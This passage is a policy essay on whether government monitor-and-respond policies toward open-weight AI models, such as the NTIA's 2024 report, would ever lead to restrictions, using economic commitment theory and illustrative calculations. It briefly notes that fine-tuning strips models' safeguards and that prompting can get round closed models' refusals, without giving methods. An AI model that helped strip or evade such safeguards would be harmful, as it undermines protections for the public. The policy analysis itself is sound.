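# Why governments that monitor open-weight AI models may never restrict them

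## What a monitor-and-respond policy promises

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all released open-weight models, and OpenAI has occasionally done so. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can change it or switch it off, and users can reach it only through the developer's service. Governments have had to decide what to do about open-weight models because a capable enough one might help people build weapons or break into computer networks, but openness also helps research, competition and privacy.

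Under a monitor-and-respond policy, a government imposes no restrictions on open-weight models now, collects evidence of risk, and acts if the risk becomes serious enough. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, set out such a policy in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). The doubt about this proposal, which otherwise sounds hard to object to, is whether a government that has chosen to wait and has prepared no means of acting will ever act.

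### Why publication cannot be undone

A model's weights are the many numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts these numbers using a great many examples. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model on their own machines, which suits a hospital or a bank with confidential data but also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. Anyone with the file can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new data, at a fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards.

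A developer cannot take back weights it has released. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no single party in control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

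Open-weight models are also difficult to monitor after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers have no central point from which to observe how people use downloaded weights. Developers must rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable closed systems or the modified versions that people post publicly. A government that wants to monitor open models starts with much the same signs.

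NTIA itself qualified this permanence. Takedown requests and similar legal tools work better on large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. Some of the biggest open models of 2026 fit this description. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one published configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised chips. A government could put pressure on the firms that host Kimi K3, but it cannot delete the model, and it has permanently lost the power to keep the file from anyone with the money and hardware to use it.

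### Three options and NTIA's choice

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the report, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments in writing it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* gave the president a choice between restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing some models, export controls, licences, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more. It might keep dangerous tools from terrorists and strategic rivals. It would also slow research, including safety research, and might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept publishing models, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights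 as speech. People also already generate child sexual abuse imagery with models far smaller than those covered by NTIA's definition of a powerful model, so a rule for large models would not address that harm.

Leaving open-weight models alone, or subsidising them, would burden developers least. NTIA rejected that approach because it would limit the government's ability to understand the risks or develop ways to reduce them.

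NTIA chose monitoring mainly because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. The standard throughout was marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. A ban would also have cut off some evidence, since outside researchers learn about models by having copies of them. Monitoring would give the government time to hire people and learn, while preserving the option to restrict certain models later.

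This is a reasonable argument, since keeping options open makes sense when better information is coming and waiting does little harm. But a government can lift a restriction later, while nobody can withdraw a published model, so the wish to keep options open may favour restricting early as much as waiting. NTIA could reply that no model of 2024 had been shown to be dangerous enough for this to matter. That reply holds only as long as the government can tell when that changes and can act when it does. The drawbacks NTIA listed for monitoring were mostly the use of public money, burdens on small companies, intrusive disclosure, and spending that might reduce risk very little. It did not list the possibility that a government would see a threshold crossed and do nothing.

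### Collect, evaluate, act

Under the policy in NTIA's *Recommendations*, the government collects evidence, compares it with thresholds, and acts on the result.

For each risk it monitors, the government should keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. An indicator can be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as the availability of some physical material. NTIA emphasized testing closed models, because what the best closed models can do today is a good guide to what open ones will do later. It wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models, and to require audits where the government had the authority.

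In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA warned against relying on size alone, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on several benchmarks. A parameter threshold between those sizes would have caught only the weaker model. In the last step, officials restrict access to models or take some other measure to reduce the risk.

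NTIA's *Appendix* contains a template that applies the whole procedure to one case. The risk is that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon, and so the chance that someone inside the country makes and uses one. The first indicator is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to no special education. The second is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop or an internet search. To assess both, evaluators would red-team the leading open and closed models, which means testing them as an attacker would. Subject experts would then judge how much the models help and whether they find substitutes for materials that are hard to buy.

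The two readings determine which cell of a grid applies, and that cell lists the possible responses. In the version below, "weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of models, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological or chemical data.

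| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | materials |
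| Specialty supplier, light regulation | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | weights | weights | do nothing | do nothing |

If the tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree can use a model to make the weapon, with materials from a supplier under no legal restriction, the government should consider restricting that class of models or the materials.

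A restriction on weights appears in eleven of the sixteen cells, but it is the only response in just two of them, both in the row where the law already controls the materials tightly. In the other nine, an agency could follow the template without restricting weights. That may well be sensible, since controlling a chemical also works against people who don't use AI. But even under the template as written, a threshold can be crossed without a trigger (an actual restriction on publishing, hosting or using weights because of the monitored risk).

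The grid also leaves out time. It gives the same reading whether testers find the capability in a closed model that only its developer holds or in an open one that a million people have downloaded. In the second case, a restriction on the weights comes after people already have copies.

### What NTIA left unfinished

The main text is imprecise in the same places as the template. The imprecision matters little in the template itself, because NTIA offered it to illustrate how decisions might go and said that it was not proposing actual thresholds.

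NTIA wrote that when an indicator reaches its threshold, the government "should consider intervening", so crossing the threshold leads to a discussion, not a specific action. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes AI companies' own safety policies as nested if-then commitments, under which a company applies specific safeguards, named in advance, if a model crosses a defined threshold. He adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep to these commitments under pressure.

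NTIA's discussion sets a demanding standard for intervention. Officials should consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, and they should also take full account of the benefits when they set the thresholds. On one reading, this counts the benefits of openness twice, once in setting the thresholds and again in deciding what to do when a model crosses one. NTIA also said that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", but it did not say how much evidence is significant.

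NTIA's report also did not settle who could lawfully act. It suggested that the government might rely on existing law, such as export-control legislation, or ask Congress for new powers, but it "does not consider questions of legal authority in detail". It named no office to make the decision and set no deadline. NTIA said the government was not yet equipped to monitor many of the risks or respond to them well.

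Some of this is to be expected from an advisory agency, which cannot set its own budget or write another department's regulations. Much of NTIA's advice was about building capacity, and it was right to leave the thresholds for biological weapons to experts in that field. Still, in July 2024 it delivered only a plan for a policy, addressed to an administration with less than six months left in office, and the government still had to build every part that would turn evidence into a restriction.

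### The policymaking runway

A restriction works best before any open-weight model has the capability in question, but NTIA conceded that the evidence to justify one might arise only after developers had built or released models with that capability. Its solution was to use what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. If closed models develop the capability first, officials can study the danger while those models' developers still control access to it, and decide whether to impose a restriction before the capability spreads.

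The latest official measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers only cyber capabilities. The best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. The runway on cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

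Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the best models by about four months on average in general capability. For each day since the start of the year, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test favours open models, which count as having caught up if they come out ahead in just 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

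The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together, it was the strongest open model yet on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It is less certain that the lag is shrinking than that it is short, because AISI found the gap narrowing but Epoch AI's estimate is a month longer than the one it published in October 2025.

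NTIA opened its public consultation in February 2024 and published its report at the end of July. That took five months, a month longer than Epoch AI's average runway, and the report advised against restricting anything for the time being. An emergency order can move much faster than a consultation if somebody has the authority to issue it. A government can also gain time by testing closed models before their release, because these public estimates count the runway only from release. But testing and any argument about what the results mean also use up part of the runway.

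### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Several writers have noticed a gap between gathering evidence and restricting models. Zhang comes closest to identifying it. Citing NTIA and AISI, he writes that governmental bodies have acknowledged that restricting the release of the most advanced open models is one of the strongest safeguards available, but that "no clear escalation mechanisms exist for acting upon it". He makes the remark in passing, in a master's paper about how to describe potential attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls governance mechanisms underdeveloped and argues for tying release decisions to concrete, testable safety criteria. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may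 leave society exposed. These are separate observations and do not form a school of thought. Because governments improvise, a missing mechanism does not by itself show that a government will fail to act.

The further-reaching claim has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that a monitor-and-respond policy will never lead to a restriction, because each year of waiting makes the first one harder to impose. The evidence stays open to dispute, governments change, users and companies come to depend on open models, and rivalry with China makes governments more reluctant to act alone. A single restriction would refute this, but only if a government imposed it because of what monitoring found rather than for another reason, such as a trade dispute.

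In the weak form, the policy does lead to restrictions, but too late or too rarely. Too late means after the weights are released, when a government can still restrict the companies that host the model, and perhaps the next model, but not the copies. Too rarely means that some risks that would justify a restriction don't lead to one. The weak form is the more plausible of the two but much harder to test, because testing it requires a judgment about when the government should have acted. An absence of restrictions doesn't prove that the policy failed, because if the risk never became serious, the policy worked as designed. Distinguishing that case from a failure requires a threshold set in advance, and NTIA left the thresholds for others to set.

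## When a promise to restrict later is believable

A government that follows a monitor-and-respond policy makes a conditional promise to restrict open-weight models later. This promise reassures the public and threatens developers, but both have to guess whether the government will want to keep it. Economists and students of technology studied such promises decades before open-weight models existed. They call a promise to act later a credible commitment if others believe it because the promiser will still have both the means and the motive to act.

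### Binding oneself

Schelling (1980) worked out the logic of such promises in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and threats first published in 1960. A threat needs no special support if the party making it would want to carry it out anyway, as when a country threatens to fight if an enemy attacks. A union's threat of a costly strike over a few cents is harder to believe, because once the threat has failed the union would rather not strike. The union has to arrange beforehand to have a reason to strike. This leads to Schelling's paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

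He gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing this limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would refuse to pay it, so the seller must take the offer or lose the sale.

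Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Law is one of the better methods. Foreign partners may expect American negotiators to concede eventually if they are free to do so, but the negotiators can't concede more than a statute allows when Congress will not meet in time to change it. A government can also stake its reputation on following through, or hand the decision to an agent who will suffer for failing to carry out the threat.

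NTIA's proposal contained no such device. It advised the government to "maintain the ability to undertake interventions", but a credible commitment also requires a reason to expect that the government will use that ability.

The wording of the promise also made it easy to escape. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can weaken an opponent's commitment by showing that its terms are ambiguous, so that the opponent's own supporters can't tell whether he has kept it. "Significant evidence of risk" is ambiguous in this way. A company that wanted to talk officials out of a restriction could accept the threshold and argue about what it meant. Replacing the phrase with a bare number would only partly solve the problem. Schelling thought a firm stand on a wage of $2.0714 was hard to believe because $2.0244 would do about as well, and that a commitment usually needs a principle behind it. A threshold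 of 62 per cent on some benchmark has the same weakness unless officials can explain what happens at 62 that doesn't happen at 60.

Another difficulty is that once a developer has published the weights, the threatened restriction can no longer deter that release. Both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, as Schelling noted of threats in general. This is a problem only if the restriction would no longer prevent enough harm to justify imposing it. Otherwise the government has its own reason to keep its promise, just as a country has its own reason to defend itself.

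### Houses on the flood plain

A government can also abandon a good plan even when it has no opponent and its goals have not changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) calls a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice available given what people have already done and assuming that officials will keep choosing in the same way. Such a policy generally produces a worse result than a fixed rule would, because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow.

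Their example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If the government would truly refuse to build dams and levees, sensible people would live elsewhere. But everyone can see that the government will protect the houses once they are there, so people build them, and the Army Corps of Engineers builds the levees. Each decision is reasonable at the time, but together they lead to an outcome the government wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented it.

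The mathematics identifies what the later government leaves out. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods, and π₂ the policy the government sets in the second. X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which people's choices respond to policy and to earlier choices. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government considers only what π₂ does from then on. The best plan would also take account of this product:

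(∂X₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how far people's early choices depend on the policy they expect. The second measures how much those choices affect welfare, both directly and through what people do next. The consistent policy is the best one only if one of these factors is zero.

For open-weight models the second factor is probably large, since it covers everything companies and developers build in the meantime. The first is harder to judge. A firm choosing a model for its product has some reason to ask whether the government might restrict it. If the firm expects leniency and builds on the model, its dependence becomes an argument for leniency. But a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI may give very little thought to what the US government will do in two years, so the flood-plain story fits the users of open-weight models better than it fits some of their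 makers.

Kydland and Prescott write that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". The officials in their account consider the whole future, but nothing makes later officials weigh the effect of their policy on decisions people made earlier. The background paper to the 2004 economics Nobel Prize, which the two men won, treats this as a fundamental problem for many policy decisions, including those on tax rates and monetary policy.

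Governments do sometimes keep promises that they later have reason to break. Once an invention exists, the best policy from that point on is to refuse a patent and let everyone use the invention. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would take this proposal seriously, because it would clearly discourage future inventors. People usually debate how long patents should last, which is a question about a rule. A promise is most at risk when officials decide each time whether to keep it, as they would under a policy that says they "should consider intervening".

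One objection to comparing open-weight models to flood plains is that flood plains are known to flood, whereas in 2024 nobody had shown that open-weight models would do serious damage. If they would not, a law restricting them would be a poor one, like a ban on building on land that does not flood.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this kind of ignorance was central to the problem. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

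Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the harms, but change is hard because so much else depends on cars. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that a society can't alter one developed technology without altering many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on people, and argues that groups with an interest in a technology form around it and obstruct later control.

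Collingridge thought some control was possible, and he advised societies to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and repair it at little expense. Publishing a model's weights does badly by this standard, much worse than offering the model through a service. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment while it is still under way.

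Croy is less convinced by the remedies. Making a new technology easy to correct costs money, and if nobody can predict the technology's effects, nobody can say how much to spend. He also doubts the dilemma itself, because it covers only knowing too little and knowing too late, and most technologies fall somewhere in between. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

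Open-weight models are closer to the electric car in this respect, since the policymaking runway of four to seven months gives officials a preview of each capability. But officials can't tell from the preview how many people will use the capability to do harm, and they have little time to find out.

### Which step is irreversible?

Waiting may still be right when better information is on its way, because a decision-maker who keeps the choice open can use that information. The classic statement of this idea, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), considers land that someone could develop now or preserve for the time being, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. An official who ignores the prospect of learning more will undervalue preservation by an amount economists call quasi-option value.

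Arrow and Fisher's reason for delay applies to the irreversible step. In their case that step was the development, and they concluded that uncertainty generally calls for some restriction of the activity. Their reasoning therefore supports waiting to regulate only if regulation is the irreversible step.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers cases where failing to act is irreversible. If a government controls the pollution of a lake and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the trout die out, another species may take their place, and cleaning the water later may not bring the trout back, just as restricting a model after its weights are published may not undo the release.

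An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 40 now or 30 next year, with a 30 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. An official who had to make a permanent decision now would allow publication, because 40 less an expected harm of 30 leaves 10, while a ban yields 0. But suppose the official can hold the weights back for a year and learn in that time whether the model is dangerous. In 70 per cent of cases it is safe and the developer publishes it, for a benefit of 30, and in the rest the official keeps the ban, which yields 0. The average result is 21, about twice as good as publishing at once.

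NTIA's best reply is that a ban would itself prevent some of the learning. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that information arrives whatever the government decides, through the passage of time or a separate research programme. In the example, if the year of delay doesn't settle the question, publishing late is worth 30 minus an expected harm of 30, or zero. So the delay is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 48 per cent chance of settling the question. As OECD's *Quasi-option value* says, there is nothing to gain from delay if it can't resolve the ignorance. A restriction that let selected researchers study the weights would keep some of the learning, and NTIA mentioned this kind of access.

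Restrictions can do irreversible damage as well. A ban might drive researchers abroad or put a small company that publishes models out of business, and repealing it would not bring either back. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that when a government cannot undo a protective policy, irreversibility tends to favour a smaller one, although benefits that rise over time favour a larger one. *Irreversible Investment* (2008) states the general rule from finance that the more uncertain the outcome, the higher the return an investor should demand before making an irreversible commitment. Supporters and opponents of restrictions can therefore both appeal to irreversibility. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in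 a sense irreversible.

It is more useful to compare restricting a model with allowing its release by how much each rules out. A government that lifts a mistaken restriction recovers much, but not all, of what it gave up. A release is permanent, but the government loses only the ability to prevent what that model makes possible. If the model can't help anyone build a weapon, the government can still restrict a later one that can. It loses that option by waiting only if the dangerous capability gets out in the meantime.

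### A government that never acts

A simple calculation brings these ideas together. Suppose that the government considers a restriction once a year, and acts in year *t* if

p × D × e > C

Here p is the probability of serious harm given the evidence so far, D is the damage that harm would do, and e is the share of the damage that a restriction could still prevent, which falls as copies spread. C is the total downside of acting, including lost research, angry companies and the political effort of doing something for the first time. The left side is the expected damage that a restriction would prevent. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and D is 100 throughout.

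| Year | p | e | Damage averted | C | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 14 | No |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 18 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 30 | No |

In the first year, the evidence is too weak to justify acting. By the third year it is six times stronger, but it is too late to prevent most of the damage, and the cost of acting has more than doubled. The government therefore never acts, even though it makes no error in any single year. Fisher and Hanemann noticed that the way a lake's ecosystem recovers can similarly be a reason to act early, or to do nothing if the lake is already too damaged.

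If the government had known in year 1 what it knows in year 3, a restriction would have averted 0.6 × 100 × 0.8, or 48, at a cost of 14. The gap between 48 and 8 comes from the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma, and it would be unfair to blame the government for all of it. If the danger stays the same and only the evidence changes, a sound estimate of 0.1 can rise to 0.6 in at most one case in six, since the later estimates must average 0.1. The table shows an unlucky case. In many of the others, the danger turns out to be small and the government was right to do nothing.

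The government comes closest to acting in year 2, when the harm averted falls short of the cost by 3. Suppose it has a prepared instrument, meaning it has arranged the legal authority, a draft order, a responsible office and the staff in advance, and that this lowers the cost by 4 in each year. The costs in years 1 to 3 are then 10, 14 and 26. The government now acts in year 2, when it averts 15 at a cost of 14, but still not in year 1 or year 3.

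The government's gain from acting in year 2 is also very small, at 1, so preparing for this risk alone would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 1. An office that could respond to several risks would be easier to justify.

A binding promise, like the house-buyer's bet, works by penalizing inaction. Suppose the president would lose 5 in reputation by breaking it. In year 2 the losses from a restriction exceed the losses it averts by 3, which is less than 5, so the president restricts. In year 3 they exceed them by 18, so the president would restrict only if the penalty were greater than 18. The government would then be losing 30 to avert a loss of 12, which is a good reason for governments to be wary of binding themselves. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that the promise could still be worthwhile if companies believed it from the start and built less on models that the government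 might restrict, because C might then never reach 30.

### What "never" depends on

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that e falls. The three rows follow one capability as it spreads, but developers keep publishing new models, and restricting the next one can prevent harms that the last one did not make possible. Suppose each generation brings dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet released openly, so e stays at 0.8. The damage averted is then 8, 24 and 48, against the original costs of 14, 18 and 30. The government acts in year 2 without any preparation. If it did not, it would have an even stronger reason to do so in year 3.

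This happens even if the share e is below 0.8, as long as it is above 0.6 in year 2 and above 0.5 in year 3. (In year 1 even a perfect restriction would avert only 10, at a cost of 14.) So the strong claim that a monitor-and-respond policy never leads to a restriction holds only if governments lose much of their power over each new generation of models, as well as over the old ones.

The runway lasts only months, and a government that reviews the matter once a year can easily miss it. A restriction also binds only developers and hosts within the government's reach, and NTIA warned that its effectiveness would depend in significant part on international agreement about its scope. If the strongest open-weight models come from abroad, e may be well below 0.8 in the first year. A government that acted quickly against a model whose developer or main hosts were within its reach would be in a much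 better position.

A falling e is not enough to produce "never" by itself. If C stayed at 14 and the rest of the original table were unchanged, the government would act in year 2, because 15 is more than 14. The result is "never" only because C rises while e falls. Entrenchment and rivalry with other countries are the usual reasons to expect this, and a prepared instrument has the opposite effect.

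The result also depends on D. If D is 200, a restriction in year 1 averts 16 at a cost of 14, so the government acts at once, on a 10 per cent chance of harm. People who think an open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic would put D far higher, and would see waiting through year 1 as a mistake. Someone who expects a modest rise in fraud may find no year in which a restriction is worthwhile. Better tests of what models can do will not settle this disagreement, because it is about the size of the harm and how much people care about it.

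The government might also never restrict models even if e does not fall and C does not rise. If p stays at 0.1, even a perfect restriction averts only 10, which is less than the cost in every year. The government could monitor each new generation of models, keep full power to restrict it, and never have sufficient reason to. This would be the right outcome if the danger was small, but a failure if p stayed low only because the tests could not detect a real danger.

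## Ambiguous evidence and the missing moment of proof

In the calculation above, everyone knew the probability of harm. Officials have to estimate it from patchy reports and tests, and then persuade others that the estimate is good enough to act on. NTIA's test is that marginal risks should substantially outweigh marginal benefits, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls "a relatively high standard".

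NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it passed all three comparisons: with closed models, with other tools and with weights already published. It aimed to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA reported that public commenters, including civil-society groups as well as Meta and Microsoft, generally agreed with the approach.

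### Six steps to a marginal risk

Much of this thinking comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared five months before NTIA's report. The paper borrows from computer security, where analysts describe a threat in detail before deciding what to do about it. It sets out a six-step method and tries it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
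|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and the likely attackers | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Establish the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Establish the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software has spread widely |
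| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Several real incidents with clear harm |
| Judge how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | Very hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
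| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The evidence on altered images was about as clear as officials could hope for. But by then anyone could run the models at home, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was generally no longer feasible to stop them spreading. They recommended acting against the images themselves and against models specially adapted to make them. The evidence justified a response but came too late to keep the general-purpose models out of circulation, which fits the weak form of the claim about monitor-and-respond policies.

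### Why the steps are hard to finish

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one. They concluded that none of those six studies was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but stressed that the studies were not necessarily flawed. More research could fill some of the gaps, but others will be hard to fill for any open-weight model.

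The threat a model poses depends heavily on which attacker the analyst has in mind. A model may help a student a great deal even if it adds nothing to what a state laboratory can already do. Zhang finds that the people who assess models before release routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or specify them inconsistently. Two teams can therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

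To establish the existing risk and defences, analysts would need to know how many people already attempt a given harm and how many fail, but these people usually have good reason to hide. Closed models are also an unreliable baseline, because users can sometimes get around their safeguards through prompting. Zhang, drawing on the second International AI Safety Report, notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

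Added risk is harder to find because there is no central record of how people use open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face alone. Investigators who find a malicious program may be unable to tell which model wrote it. Officials can run their own tests, but they also have to cover versions whose safeguards users have removed.

Judging how easily society can defend itself means forecasting how attackers and defenders will use models that do not exist yet, and the assumptions behind such forecasts quickly go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026, closed models found previously unknown software flaws and used them to break into another company's servers.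 The rating may well have been right at the time, but an official could not rely on it now.

Even an official who completed all six steps would not know whether to restrict a model. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out what society loses when a developer decides against open release. NTIA's standard requires weighing risks against benefits, but the agency wrote in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do.

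The lack of records hides benefits as well as harms. For example, nobody counts the hospitals that run an open model on confidential files. These gaps therefore don't make open models look consistently better or worse than they are, but they do favour the existing policy, which under NTIA's plan is to restrict nothing.

### Ten small releases

NTIA had a good reason to compare each new model with weights people can already download. If a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, banning it prevents nothing. But every release raises the baseline for the next one, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

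Suppose developers publish ten open-weight models in turn. Each adds 3 units a year of expected harm from misuse and 2 units of benefit. Suppose officials take "substantially outweigh" to mean "exceed by at least 5 units."

| Release | Harm this model adds | Benefit this model adds | Total added harm | Total added benefit | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4th | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
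| 5th | 3 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 10th | 3 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

No single release comes near the standard, because each has a gap of only 1. After ten releases, the world is worse off by 10, twice the amount that would have justified a restriction. Treating "substantially" as a ratio would not solve the problem. If the harm had to be at least double the benefit, even the ten models together would avoid restriction, since their total harm of 30 is only one and a half times their total benefit of 20, and the losses could grow without limit.

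Tests that miss small increases in harm make this worse. If tests can detect only a rise of 10 or more, officials who compare each model with the previous one will find no difference ten times in a row, while officials who compare each model with a world without open models will find a difference at the fourth release.

But a large total harm doesn't by itself make the policy wrong. If each model brought benefits of 4 instead of 2, the ten would still add 30 in harm, but they would add 40 in benefits, and the government would have been right to allow them all. The baseline causes trouble only when each model does slightly more harm than good, or when nobody can tell whether it does.

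Officials also cannot solve the problem by measuring every model against a world without any. The first five models have already added a harm of 15, and banning the sixth would avert only 3 more. Officials would do better to consider several future releases together. A rule covering the sixth to the tenth would avert a harm of 15 and forgo benefits of 10, which just meets the standard. NTIA's wording allows this because it refers to restricting a "future set" of models. But officials would have to defend a judgment about five models that nobody has built, and NTIA conceded that research on released models cannot measure in advance what a future release will add.

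Something similar happened when OpenAI prepared to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that it scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge for biological work, and that the best open and closed models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open models already performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so it added little on this test, even though open models as a group had come close to expert level. NTIA wrote that distributing an unsafe open model is not made wise by the fact that equally unsafe systems exist, but it gave no rule for what to do when each developer can point to the previous developer's model.

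### Four successes against five

Scores on biology tests may also be weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

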